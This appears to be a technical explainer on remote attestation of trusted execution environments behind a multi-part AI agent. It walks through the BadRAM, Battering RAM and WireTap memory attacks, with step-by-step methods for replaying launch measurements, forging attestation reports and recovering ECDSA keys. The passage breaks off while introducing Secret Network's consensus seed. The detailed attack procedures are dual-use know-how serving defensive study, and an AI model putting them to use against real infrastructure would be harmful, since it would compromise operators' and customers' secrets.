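# When one trusted execution environment in an AI agent's attestation chain is broken

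## How attestation works and what an agent's chain of attestations claims

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program or a virtual machine from the operator of the computer it runs on. Cloud customers use TEEs to process confidential data on machines that belong to someone else. Because customers cannot inspect those machines, the processor produces an attestation report, a signed statement of which software the hardware loaded and which firmware versions protect it. Requesting and checking this report over a network is called remote attestation.

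An AI agent often consists of several programs. One plans the work, another runs the language model, and others operate tools or take over parts of the task. These programs may run on different machines, with processors from different makers, and each machine can produce its own attestation report. Anyone who wants assurance about the whole agent has to combine these reports. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers broke the protection behind reports from all the main server processors, which raises the question of how much of the combined assurance remains when one report becomes worthless.

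### What a TEE protects, and from whom

On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) can read and change everything in memory. A cloud provider can therefore access its customers' data in memory, because it owns both the hardware and the hypervisor. Encryption protects the data on disk and on the network, but ordinary programs can only work on decrypted data. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted data exist. In the doctoral thesis *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, Wilke (2025) attributes their limited use to their slow speed.

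With a TEE, the customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider's software, but still has to trust the processor vendor. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the result as a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data.

Data inside the processor is unencrypted, and access rules keep other software away from it. A hardware engine encrypts the data before it leaves for the memory modules. The engine's main purpose was to defeat cold boot attacks, in which a thief moves a memory module to another computer and reads it there. These attacks work on unencrypted memory because the chips hold their contents for a while after losing power, especially when cold.

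Even so, the operator's software still schedules the protected program, assigns its memory and can stop it at any moment. Wilke shows how much an attacker can infer with this control. The host can block access to memory pages to track which 4 KB page the program touches, and it can set a hardware timer to interrupt the program after single instructions.

Four products matter for the cases that follow:

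- Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), released in 2015, protects a part of a single program, known as an enclave.
- AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), released in 2020, protects a whole virtual machine.
- Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), available in processors since December 2023, also protects a whole virtual machine.
- Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, which arrived with the Hopper generation of chips, extends the protected area from the processor to the GPU, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.

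A virtual machine that runs under TDX or SEV-SNP is called a confidential virtual machine. Existing software runs in one with few changes, whereas developers at first had to rewrite programs for SGX. The industry has therefore moved towards the virtual-machine designs.

### One attestation, step by step

To run a program in a confidential virtual machine, a customer sends the provider an initial image containing the firmware and software the machine starts with. The provider's software can load this image only through an interface that the vendor's trusted component controls. During loading, that component computes a hash of the image's contents and their layout in memory. This hash, called the measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. Once loading ends, the interface closes and the virtual machine starts at a fixed entry point. If the provider adds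 a back door to the image, the measurement changes.

The provider can read the initial image, so it must not contain passwords or keys. Those have to arrive later, and attestation decides whether they do:

1. The verifier, the program that checks attestation reports, sends a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use.
2. The virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It passes the nonce and the public key, or a hash of them, to the hardware.
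3. The hardware assembles a report from the measurement, the firmware versions, some security settings and the data from step 2. It signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the vendor through a chain of certificates, that the firmware versions are recent enough, that the measurement equals the expected value, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
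5. The relying party, which acts on the verifier's verdict, opens an encrypted channel to the public key in the report and sends its secrets through it.

The nonce stops an attacker from presenting an old report. The public key ties the report to one connection, since only the virtual machine that asked for the report holds the matching private key. Edgeless Systems' product Contrast uses a report that carries a digest of the relying party's nonce and the virtual machine's public key, according to the company's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*.

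On AMD machines, a separate security processor signs the attestation. On Intel machines, as Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains, the hardware first produces a local report that has no value outside the machine. A small Intel program called the Quoting Enclave then confirms that the report comes from the same machine and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote. The Quoting Enclave is itself an SGX enclave, so every machine that offers TDX attestation also depends on SGX.

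The contents of a measurement vary between deployments. In the virtual machines of the blockchain project Secret Network, it covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the file systems and the file that lists the application's containers, according to the project's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields*. TDX splits this kind of information across several values, including one for the TDX module, the Intel software layer between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. When the security company CENSUS tested a TDX machine on Google's cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), it could calculate some of these values in advance and match them exactly. It found no public way to rebuild the TDX module and compare hashes, so a customer had to accept the vendor's value.

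A matching measurement shows which program is running, but that program may still be untrustworthy. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, which describes moving the relay between an agent and its model provider into an enclave. A measurement is reassuring only if someone has read the source code and can rebuild the same image from it. The team kept the trusted part of the relay to 851 lines to make that practical. In a trial with ten planted violations of the relay's security rules, one off-the-shelf coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

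The same authors give a formal version of what the hardware promises. It has three parts:

- *Execution integrity:* the loaded program runs faithfully on its inputs.
- *Memory confidentiality:* the host learns nothing about the program's secrets beyond a stated leakage, such as message lengths and timing.
- *Attestation unforgeability:* nobody without the platform's root key can produce an acceptable report for a run that never took place.

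Each part requires the attacker's chance of success, or for confidentiality the attacker's advantage over a blind guess, to be negligible. The three parts are formally separate, but in practice a remote party sees only the report, so if unforgeability fails, that party can't rely on the other two either. Someone who can forge reports can describe an enclave that does not exist and run the program outside any enclave.

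Attestation has two further gaps that matter for agents. The measurement describes the software as it was when loaded, so it stays the same if an attacker subverts the program a week later. A report also does not identify who has the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that standard attestation cannot distinguish a server in a guarded data centre from the same model on an attacker's workbench.

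### The certificate chains of Intel, AMD and Nvidia

A signature on a report is worth something only if the verifier knows whose key made it. Each vendor therefore publishes a root certificate, and a series of signatures leads from that root down to the individual machine:

- Intel: root certificate → certificate authority for machine keys → Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) of the machine → attestation key → report
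- AMD: root key → SEV signing key → Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) of the chip → report
- Nvidia: root certificate → intermediate certificates → key of the individual GPU → report

Intel's SGX and TDX both rely on a single Intel-signed enclave, which uses the PCK to certify attestation keys (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The attestation keys then sign reports.

AMD's chain is one link shorter because the VCEK signs reports directly. According to the IETF's draft standard *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), the chip derives this key from its own secret and its firmware's patch level. The VCEK's certificate lists the same patch levels, as the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes. The verifier can compare them with the versions in the report.

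The procedure for an Nvidia GPU looks much the same from outside. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on Nvidia's forum, lists the steps: generate a nonce, obtain signed measurements from the GPU, validate its certificate chain, check the signature, and compare the measurements with reference values. Nvidia runs separate services for checking reports, supplying reference values and providing certificate status. Customers can use a different verifier, but they still depend on Nvidia. Intel's verification service also accepts GPU reports, but according to Intel's *GPU attestation*, even its local verifier gets reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

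CENSUS found that the GPU's attestation report covers the firmware on the GPU but not the driver, the program on the main processor through which all work reaches the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the two chips while the GPU's measurements stay correct. A verifier therefore has to check the driver through the attestation of the virtual machine in which it runs.

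A verifier also needs to know that both reports come from the same installation. CENSUS wrote its own procedure because Intel's combined CPU and GPU attestation did not work on Google's cloud at the time. The server put a hash of its certificate into the TDX report. The client checked that report and then requested the GPU's result over a connection that used the same certificate. Secret Network instead places the nonce from the GPU's attestation inside the SEV-SNP report. In both designs, the link between the GPU and the machine can be trusted only if the processor's report can be trusted.

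### Deterministic memory encryption and missing freshness

Memory encryption has to be fast, because it delays every access that the processor's caches cannot serve. Server TEEs apply the AES cipher to blocks of 16 bytes and mix the block's physical address into the calculation. Wilke writes AMD's version as

Enc(m, p) = AES_K(m ⊕ T(p)) ⊕ T(p)

where m is the block of data, p its address, K the virtual machine's key and ⊕ the bitwise exclusive-or. T(p) is a mask that depends on the address and on random values from the machine's last start. While the machine runs, K and T(p) stay the same for a given address. The result then depends on m alone, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic.

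Chuang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three operations on one address. A program writes zeros there, then ones, then zeros again. Someone watching the memory bus, the connection between processor and memory modules, might see this:

| Data | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|
| zeros | 9c41… |
| ones | 07be… |
| zeros | 9c41… |

The observer cannot decrypt anything without the key, but can see that the value changed and then changed back. If the program's code is public and clears the address at the start, the observer also knows that 9c41… is the ciphertext for zeros at this address. With more observations like this, the observer can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their values. Zeros encrypt differently at another address because T(p) differs, so the observer needs a separate dictionary for each address.

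Intel (2026) acknowledges the problem in a technical paper on memory protection and advises developers to mix random values into predictable data. Adding these values once just makes the dictionary larger, so they have to change with every write, which takes up extra memory.

The first version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, did not have this weakness. It kept a counter for each block and used a new counter value for every write, so two writes of zeros produced ciphertexts that looked unrelated. It also protected against tampering by giving each block an authentication code, a short tag that only the processor could compute. If someone changed a block, it would no longer match its tag.

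Tags alone do not stop an attacker from recording a block with its tag and putting both back later, because the old tag still matches the old block. Preventing this requires freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written there. Client SGX provided freshness with a Merkle tree, in which each level authenticates the one below. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, out of an attacker's reach, so an old block did not match it.

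The processor had to check a path through the tree on every read and update that path on every write. By Wilke's account, the tree and tags took up about 25% extra memory, and all enclaves on a machine had to share at most 256 MB. Cloud customers wanted to put whole applications in enclaves. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel's engineers removed the tree. Each additional level multiplies the protected memory by eight but also adds a memory access, and the extra traffic was already hurting workload performance. Without the tree, server SGX can protect up to 512 GB per processor.

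The price shows in Intel's own account of what the designs protect against an attacker with physical access. The entries for client SGX come from Johnson and colleagues, the others from Intel's 2026 paper:

| Property | Client SGX | Server SGX and TDX, basic mode | Server SGX and TDX, with authentication codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | yes | partial | partial |
| Integrity | yes | no | partial |
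| Freshness | yes | no | no |

"Partial" confidentiality means the encryption protects against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, as in a cold boot attack, but not against one who watches it change. The optional authentication codes are stored in the same memory modules as the data, so an attacker can restore an old block along with its old code. AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts ordinary memory without integrity or freshness.

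The vendors fill the gap with access rules that guard against software attacks. On Intel servers, a marker records which memory belongs to a TEE, and other software that tries to read that memory gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a protected virtual machine's memory, though in its original form it lets the hypervisor read the ciphertext. These rules don't stop a device on the memory bus, outside the processor. Both companies treat attacks with such devices as outside the scope of their products, AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). That position is defensible if every machine is in a guarded data centre, but much weaker if a relying party accepts any machine with a valid report. On Intel machines, these attacks can also affect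 attestation itself, because the enclaves that handle the signing keys use the same memory.

### An example agent and its composite claim

Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices. Its parts run with different cloud operators:

- A *planner* in a TDX virtual machine breaks the task into steps and assigns them.
- A *model*, the language model that the planner consults, runs on an attested Nvidia GPU. The GPU belongs to the planner's machine, and its driver runs inside the planner's virtual machine.
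- A *tool server* in a SEV-SNP virtual machine searches the company's records and submits payments.
- A *sub-agent* in an SGX enclave checks suppliers' bank details.
- A *key service* holds the database password, the payment credentials and the keys with which the parts recognise one another. It releases them to whatever passes attestation.

The key service is needed because the initial images must not contain secrets. Its policy lists the accepted measurements, minimum firmware versions and the vendors' root certificates. The service checks only attestation, so anyone who can produce a passing report for the tool server receives the payment credentials.

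False messages can do as much damage as stolen secrets, because an agent carries out the tool calls it receives. Xie and colleagues observe that one altered shell command is enough to run an attacker's code on a developer's machine. A false answer from the sub-agent could make the invoice agent pay the wrong account, even if no secret leaked.

The company wants to rely on one statement about all of this, the composite claim: *every part of the agent runs the software that the company approved, inside a genuine TEE with up-to-date firmware, and nobody outside those TEEs can read or alter the data and keys that the parts hold and exchange.*

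Four reports support that sentence, from the planner's virtual machine, the GPU, the tool server and the sub-agent, but they are not fully independent. The planner's and the sub-agent's reports both end at Intel's root certificate, and an SGX enclave signs the planner's report even though the planner runs under TDX. The GPU's report has its own certificate chain, but it proves little without the planner's report to cover the driver, so only the tool server's report is independent of Intel.

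## BadRAM and Battering RAM: a memory attack, its patch and the attack on the patch

The invoice agent's tool server runs on an AMD machine. In December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham published BadRAM, an attack that makes such a machine produce a valid attestation report for software the customer never approved. AMD released a firmware fix and added a bit to its reports to show that the fix had worked. Less than a year later, the same researchers bypassed the fix with a second attack, Battering RAM, which also broke Intel SGX.

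### Two addresses for one memory cell

When a server starts, its BIOS (the firmware that prepares the hardware for the operating system) reads a small chip on each memory module that describes the module, including its size. The BIOS then sets up the processor's memory controller to match. Nothing authenticates the description, so the BIOS will accept one that has been altered.

De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, used about $10 of equipment to rewrite a memory module's description so that the module appeared twice its actual size. The processor then uses one more address bit than the module has, and the module ignores the extra bit. Suppose a module has eight cells with three-digit binary addresses but is described as having sixteen. The processor sends four-digit addresses, but the module uses only the last three digits, so addresses 0101 and 1101 reach the same cell.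 Two such addresses are called aliases.

Aliases are dangerous because SEV-SNP protects memory by address. If address 0101 belongs to a confidential virtual machine, the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to it. But the hypervisor can still write to the alias 1101, which the processor treats as ordinary memory, and that write goes to the protected cell.

Real address layouts are more complicated than this example. On the team's AMD server, the memory had several regions, each with its own pattern of aliases. The attacker only has to search for the aliases once, because the layout stays the same until someone changes the memory configuration.

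A BadRAM attacker needs administrator control of the host, which TEEs are supposed to withstand, and one-time physical access to a memory module. Wilke, whose thesis includes the full BadRAM paper, suggests that this access could come through a malicious employee of the cloud provider or tampering in the supply chain. After modifying the module, the attacker can work remotely, and the server contains no added hardware for an inspector to find. The only earlier hardware attack to extract anything from SGX's memory encryption needed a $170,000 device and revealed only which addresses a program used.

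Some attackers may not need physical access. The industry standard requires manufacturers to write-protect the description, but at least two of the modules the team examined lacked this protection, so software could potentially rewrite their descriptions. Both were desktop models that did not fit the team's servers, so the researchers did not demonstrate a purely remote attack on SEV-SNP.

### Replaying a launch measurement

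SEV-SNP tracks protected memory in the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for each 4 KB page. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the address at which that machine expects to find it. The processor checks this table before it lets the hypervisor write to a page. AMD promises that if a virtual machine can read a private page, it will always read the value it last wrote there.

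The table sits unencrypted in main memory, and only an address rule keeps the hypervisor from changing it. Through an alias, the team could edit both the table and the pages it protects. They swapped two pages of a running virtual machine without triggering the hardware's check. They could also overwrite protected data, but without the encryption key they could not choose what the new data would decrypt to.

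The team attacked attestation by writing back old data whose meaning it already knew. While a virtual machine loads, AMD's security processor keeps the measurement in a page of main memory, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) calls the guest context page. The security processor encrypts these pages with its own key, which is the same for every virtual machine and changes only when the server restarts. Because the encryption is deterministic and lacks freshness, an encrypted measurement from one virtual machine remains valid for the next if both context pages have the same physical address, which the hypervisor chooses.

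The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker starts the customer's genuine image, copies the encrypted measurement from the context page and shuts the virtual machine down.
2. The attacker adds a backdoor to the image and loads it, with the context page at the same address as before. The security processor computes a measurement that differs from the genuine one.
3. Before loading ends, the attacker uses an alias to overwrite the new encrypted measurement with the copy from step 1.
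4. The security processor decrypts the page, obtains the genuine measurement and allows the virtual machine to start. Every report it signs for this virtual machine contains the genuine measurement.

A verifier cannot detect the substitution, because a genuine AMD chip signed the report and its signature, certificates, nonce and firmware versions are all correct. The attacker never learns the signing key. SEV-SNP also has an optional safeguard: the customer supplies the expected measurement in advance, and the security processor refuses to start a VM whose measurement differs. This safeguard also fails, because the comparison takes place after step 3.

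The researchers carried out the whole attack on a common kind of deployment, in which a virtual machine boots from a small initial image, sends its attestation report to the customer and receives the key to an encrypted disk. Their backdoor passed this key to the host, which could then read and change everything on the disk. Once the virtual machine continues booting from the disk, the customer can no longer check the initial environment for the backdoor. In the invoice agent, the key service would likewise release the payment credentials to a backdoored tool server.

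### Why the attack largely failed on SGX and TDX

Client SGX has freshness, so replay does not work there. The team could still use an alias to see which parts of the ciphertext changed. This located an enclave's writes to within 64 bytes, whereas tracking memory pages locates them only to within 4 KB. The leak can expose secrets in carelessly written programs, but it doesn't let anyone forge a report.

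Server SGX and TDX do not check that data read from memory is the latest version, so an attacker who could write to their memory could replay old data, as on AMD machines. Intel's engineers foresaw aliases when they dropped the integrity tree. Johnson and colleagues describe two defences, each against a different kind of alias.

Intel defends against aliases that lie outside protected memory by storing its marker for TEE memory in the memory module, in spare bits next to the data. An alias leads to the same cell and marker, so the hypervisor gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext whichever address it reads. If the hypervisor writes through the alias, the marker changes, and when an enclave next reads the data, the processor detects the mismatch and disables SGX. AMD's table is not linked to the data in this way and has separate entries for the two addresses, even though they lead to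 the same cell.

The marker does not help when both addresses lie inside protected memory, for example when one belongs to the victim's enclave and the other to the attacker's. Johnson and colleagues concluded that they could not add hardware to detect these aliases at runtime. Instead, trusted firmware checks for them at boot, before SGX becomes available.

Wilke's thesis reports tests of both defences. On a server with SGX, enclaves still worked when the protected region was small enough to contain no aliases, and reads from outside the region returned only zeros. When the team enlarged the region to include aliases, the server failed to boot into its operating system. A TDX server with manipulated modules booted, but the team could not start TDX or SGX on it.

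### AMD's boot-time check and the new bit

The researchers notified AMD in February 2024. AMD responded on 10 December with security bulletin AMD-SB-3015, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. AMD rates the flaw as medium, 5.3 out of 10, and lists the third and fourth generations of its EPYC server processors, code-named Milan and Genoa, as affected, along with their variants. The fix requires a new BIOS from the server manufacturer and a newer version of the SEV firmware. An updated machine searches for aliases each time it starts.

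Wilke describes a method that tests one address bit at a time, so the search for aliases doesn't have to cover every address. The firmware takes two addresses that differ only in that bit, writes a random value to one and reads the other. If it reads the same value, the module ignores the bit and the two addresses are aliases. A machine with forty address bits would need about forty of these tests.

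The update alone did not protect customers, because a malicious host can keep the old firmware and still produce reports with valid signatures. AMD therefore added a bit named ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE to the attestation report, in a field that describes the state of the platform. AMD defines a value of one to mean that the machine has completed its search for aliases since it last restarted and has none. The signature covers the bit, so the host can't change it in a finished report without invalidating the signature.

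A verifier written before December 2024 ignores this bit and accepts a report with either value. To benefit from the fix, the operator of the verifier had to make two changes:

- *Require the bit.* The verifier has to read ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE and reject any report in which it is zero.
- *Raise the minimum firmware version.* The verifier should no longer accept SEV firmware older than the fixed releases.

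The version requirement is not enough on its own, because a recent version number shows only that the firmware can run the check. The bit shows that the check ran and found nothing. Asad and colleagues tell verifiers to require both. They also describe a newer report format with separate fields for the mitigations active when the virtual machine started and those active when it requested the report. These fields are also meant to distinguish a machine with a working mitigation from one that merely has newer firmware.

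Stricter verification also rejects untampered machines whose manufacturer has not yet supplied the new BIOS, so a customer can require the bit only after the cloud provider has updated its servers. Until then, a customer who relaxes the rule remains open to BadRAM on every machine the verifier accepts.

The ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE bit has since become harder to interpret. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a different physical attack, which could let an attacker run code on the security processor. The bulletin lists fixed firmware versions for standard EPYC server processors, all from November and December 2025, and beside them it again lists bit 5 of the platform field, the position of ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE. Milan and Genoa machines with the 2024 fix could already set that bit, so by itself it can't show whether they have the later fix. AMD notes that Milan's boot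 loader version number did not change either. To confirm the later fix, an operator has to look for other evidence in the attestation report.

AMD also advised customers to use memory modules that lock their description. This helps against remote attackers but does little against someone with physical access to the module, because the industry standard requires the lock to be reversible.

### Battering RAM: aliases that appear after the check

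A search at boot is useful only if the memory behaves the same way afterwards. Wilke warned in a thesis that manipulated memory hardware could easily hide from such a search. In slides from May 2025, De Meulemeester and colleagues wrote "TOCTOU" with a question mark beside the boot-time check. TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use", is a class of flaw in which an attacker changes something after a system checks it but before the system relies on it.

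That September, the team presented hardware that did this. Battering RAM uses an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. It cost about $50 to build and works with DDR4, the older of the two memory generations common in servers. During boot, the interposer passes every address on unchanged, so the BIOS detects a module of the correct size and the alias check finds nothing. Then, the researchers say, "with just a flip of a switch, our interposer turns malicious" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). From then on, the board alters some of the address signals so that an access to one address reaches another.

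The board can be this cheap because it manipulates only addresses and does not have to record the data on the memory bus. Software on the host carries out the rest of the attack. Unlike a BadRAM module, the interposer has to stay in the server during the attack, so a careful inspection could find it. KU Leuven says the attack requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

On SEV-SNP, the interposer made the attack on attestation work again, even on machines with AMD's fix. The attacker lets the server boot normally, then turns on the aliases and replays the genuine measurement as before. The resulting report has a valid signature, a recent firmware version, the expected measurement and an alias bit of one, so a verifier that follows all of AMD's advice on BadRAM accepts it.

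On server SGX, Battering RAM could read and write a victim enclave's memory in plaintext, which was worse than anything BadRAM had achieved there. The interposer can create an alias between two addresses that both lie inside protected memory, so the marker has the right value for both. The boot-time search was the only defence against such aliases, and it has already finished by the time the interposer creates one.

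This access lets an attacker read an enclave's plaintext because, as Johnson and colleagues explain, SGX uses one encryption key for all enclaves and relies on access rules to keep them apart. The ciphertext depends on the key, the address and the data, but not on which enclave wrote it. An attacker can therefore save a block of the victim's ciphertext and write it back when the attacker's own enclave occupies the same address. The processor then decrypts the block for the attacker. The attacker can also reverse the method to place chosen data in the victim's enclave. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so this method does not expose its plaintext.

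With access to enclave memory, the researchers extracted the machine's provisioning key, the secret from which its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) derives. Anyone with the provisioning key can certify a new attestation key and sign reports for enclaves that never existed. An attacker can extract the key from an Intel machine once, remove the interposer and go on forging reports on any computer, whereas an attack on an AMD machine needs the aliases each time a backdoored virtual machine starts.

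This interposer did not work against TDX because TDX runs on servers with DDR5 memory. The researchers expected that an alias between two TDX virtual machines could get past the marker. They considered TDX's optional authentication codes robust against simple aliasing, because an attacker can use an alias to restore old data but not the code that the processor stored with it. Restoring both would require an interposer that also records and replays the data signals, which is much harder to build. A successor to Battering RAM has since extended this family of attacks to DDR5.

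### The vendors' replies

AMD responded on 30 September 2025 with bulletin AMD-SB-3024, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The company said it plans no mitigation because the attack is outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position. According to SecurityWeek, both companies noted that the attack requires physical access.

There are practical reasons for treating BadRAM differently from Battering RAM. A manipulated module reports the wrong size at every boot, so firmware can catch it, and some attackers could exploit BadRAM through software alone. Boot firmware cannot detect an interposer that behaves correctly during the check.

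The threat model is now a weaker reason for AMD not to fix the attack. Wilke quotes AMD as excluding attacks on the memory bus of a running machine because they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". A $50 board undercuts the claim about resources, although the attacker still needs local access. AMD also placed the attack in its August 2026 bulletin outside its threat model, but still supplied firmware updates as an additional layer of defence.

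A lasting solution would require new hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues name two options. One is memory encryption with integrity and freshness, which slowed programs by up to 14% in client SGX, according to Wilke. Academic designs have since reduced the overhead of the integrity tree, but manufacturers have not adopted them. The other option is to integrate the memory closely with the processor, which leaves less room for an interposer but limits memory capacity and makes upgrades difficult.

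### How long a passed check stays true

AMD defines the alias bit to mean both that the alias check has completed since the last reset and that the machine has no aliases. The first remains true until the next reset, but the firmware's evidence for the second comes only from the moment of the check. If someone activates an interposer after that, the machine has aliases but the bit remains at one. The security processor still set the bit correctly and signed an accurate record of a check that passed.

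A nonce proves that the report is new, but the facts in the report may be much older. Suppose the key service requests a new report from the tool server every hour, and the server last booted three weeks ago. The service will have collected about 500 valid signatures, all of which rest on the same boot-time check. Restarting the server forces another check, which the interposer will pass again.

Asad and colleagues write that the platform field lets a verifier confirm the security posture of the environment in which a virtual machine started. This works well for settings inside the processor, such as whether two programs may share a core, because the processor enforces them. But the alias bit describes how a component outside the processor behaves, and an attacker can change that behaviour without involving the processor.

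A verifier should still require the bit, because it rules out the $10 attack and any version of it that needs no physical access. Reports in the newer format also identify the processor model, so a cautious company could refuse Milan machines, which use DDR4. That rule would stop the $50 interposer but not its DDR5 successor. The company would need to know who has had access to the server to judge whether someone might have installed either device, and an SEV-SNP report has no field for that.

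## WireTap: one stolen SGX key and the secrets of a whole network

WireTap, an attack on server SGX by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, became public at the end of September 2025 together with Battering RAM, another attack on server SGX. WireTap records memory traffic without altering it, and the researchers recovered an SGX machine's attestation key from the recordings. Using a key recovered this way, they forged a report, joined a blockchain's test network, and received the secret that protects the data on all of its machines.

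### Recording encrypted memory traffic

Like Battering RAM, WireTap uses an interposer on DDR4 memory, but WireTap's interposer copies the signals to a logic analyser, which records them. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the team needed only second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 and extracted the key within 45 minutes.

Memory traffic normally moves too fast for cheap equipment to record, so the researchers slowed it down. They also had to get the right data onto the memory bus, because a processor keeps recently used data in its caches, where an interposer can't record it. Attackers who control the host's operating system can flush the caches when they choose, which sends the data to memory in encrypted form. The interposer then records the ciphertext that SGX hides from software on the host.

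### How a dictionary reveals the one-time number

The Quoting Enclave signs reports with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The attestation key is a secret whole number, d. For each signature, the enclave picks a secret random number, k, which it uses only once. It computes a number r from k, and then a number s from k, r, d and the hash h of the report. The signature consists of r and s. Recovering k from r is infeasible at real key sizes, so someone who sees only the signature learns neither k nor d.

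The attacker looks for k in the memory traffic. Signing programs usually work through k in small pieces, and each piece has few enough possible values to list in a dictionary. Nobody can build a dictionary for the complete number, because a 256-bit k fills two 16-byte blocks, each with 2¹²⁸ possible values.

Suppose a program takes two bits of k at a time and writes them to the same address, in a block whose other contents never change. Only four ciphertexts can then appear at that address:

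| Piece of k | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|
| 00 | a35e… |
| 01 | 1f90… |
| 10 | d84b… |
| 11 | 62c7… |

If the recording shows a35e…, 1f90… and 62c7… in that order, the pieces are 00, 01 and 11. Together they form the binary number 000111, so k is 7. A real k would have 128 such pieces, but the dictionary would still need only four entries. Intel also describes WireTap as building a dictionary from the ciphertext of low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values.

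The attacker must also learn which ciphertext corresponds to which value. Server SGX makes this easier because all enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key. An attacker could run an enclave at the physical address that the Quoting Enclave will later use, write each possible value there and record the resulting ciphertext. These records stay valid until the machine restarts and generates a new key.

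Cryptographic programmers' standard defence against observers is constant-time code, which performs the same operations and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. An attacker therefore can't learn the secret by timing the program or tracking its memory pages. Constant-time code does not help here, because the program still writes different values for different secrets, and deterministic encryption turns them into different ciphertexts.

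Constant-time code can make the attack easier. Ordinary code might skip a write when a piece of k is zero, or write to an address that depends on the secret. Constant-time code writes to the same address at every step, which gives the attacker a complete series of ciphertexts to look up in one dictionary. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on software defences against side channels, reports that constant-time programs are particularly vulnerable to this kind of leak, although they resist others well.

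### From the one-time number to the private key

ECDSA computes the second half of the signature as

s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

where n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. The attacker knows h, because it is the hash of a report the attacker can read, and knows r and s from the signature. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. Once the dictionary has supplied k, only d is missing. Multiplying both sides by k, subtracting h and dividing by r gives

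d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

A toy example shows the calculation with n = 23, h = 5, k = 7, r = 9 and s = 19. (The value of r is chosen for easy arithmetic and does not come from a real curve.)

1. Multiply s by k and subtract h: 19 × 7 − 5 = 128.
2. Take the remainder after division by 23: 128 = 5 × 23 + 13, so the result is 13.
3. Divide by r. In arithmetic mod 23, dividing by 9 is the same as multiplying by 18, because 9 × 18 = 162 = 7 × 23 + 1. So the attacker computes 13 × 18 = 234.
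4. Take the remainder again: 234 = 10 × 23 + 4, so d = 4.

Signing with d = 4 confirms the result. The sum h + r·d is 5 + 36 = 41, which is 18 modulo 23. Dividing by 7 modulo 23 means multiplying by 10, because 7 × 10 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. The product 18 × 10 = 180 is 19 modulo 23, which matches s.

With n = 23, an attacker could try every possible key. Real keys have 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far too many to try. But a computer can evaluate the formula in a fraction of a second at either size, and one signature with a known k is enough to recover d. If the attacker misreads a piece of k, the resulting d will not match the public key, and the attacker can have the machine sign another report and try again.

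An attacker who has d can sign forged reports on any computer, as with the provisioning key that Battering RAM extracted. The certificates are genuine because Intel's enclave certified this attestation key before the theft. The machine in the experiment was in what the researchers call "fully trusted status", so its firmware versions were acceptable too. The forged reports passed verification by Intel's own library, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

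### Possible repairs

According to SecurityWeek, the researchers proposed several fixes, including abandoning deterministic memory encryption, which would require new processors, and mixing unpredictable data into each encrypted block, which Intel also advises. Secret Network's developers said they were looking into hardening Intel's Quoting Enclave themselves, but called this complex and risky.

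Another proposal is to encrypt the signature inside the report. An attacker who has read k from memory can calculate r, but the formula for d also needs s, which the encryption would hide. The protection would fail if the attacker could also act as the verifier who decrypts the signature.

The team also suggested requiring memory buses too fast for cheap recorders. This would make an attack more expensive but wouldn't remove the leak, and within a month the same researchers had recorded traffic on faster DDR5 memory. Intel placed WireTap outside its threat model, as it did with Battering RAM.

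### One forged report and a network's seed

Secret Network is a blockchain that runs programs, known as smart contracts, on encrypted data. Its nodes are servers with different owners. Several nodes repeat each computation to agree on the result, so they all need to decrypt the same data. They do this with keys derived from a shared consensus seed, a random 256-bit number. SGX is supposed to hide the seed even from the people who run the nodes. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* compares the seed to a master key, because anyone who obtained it could decrypt the state of the entire network.

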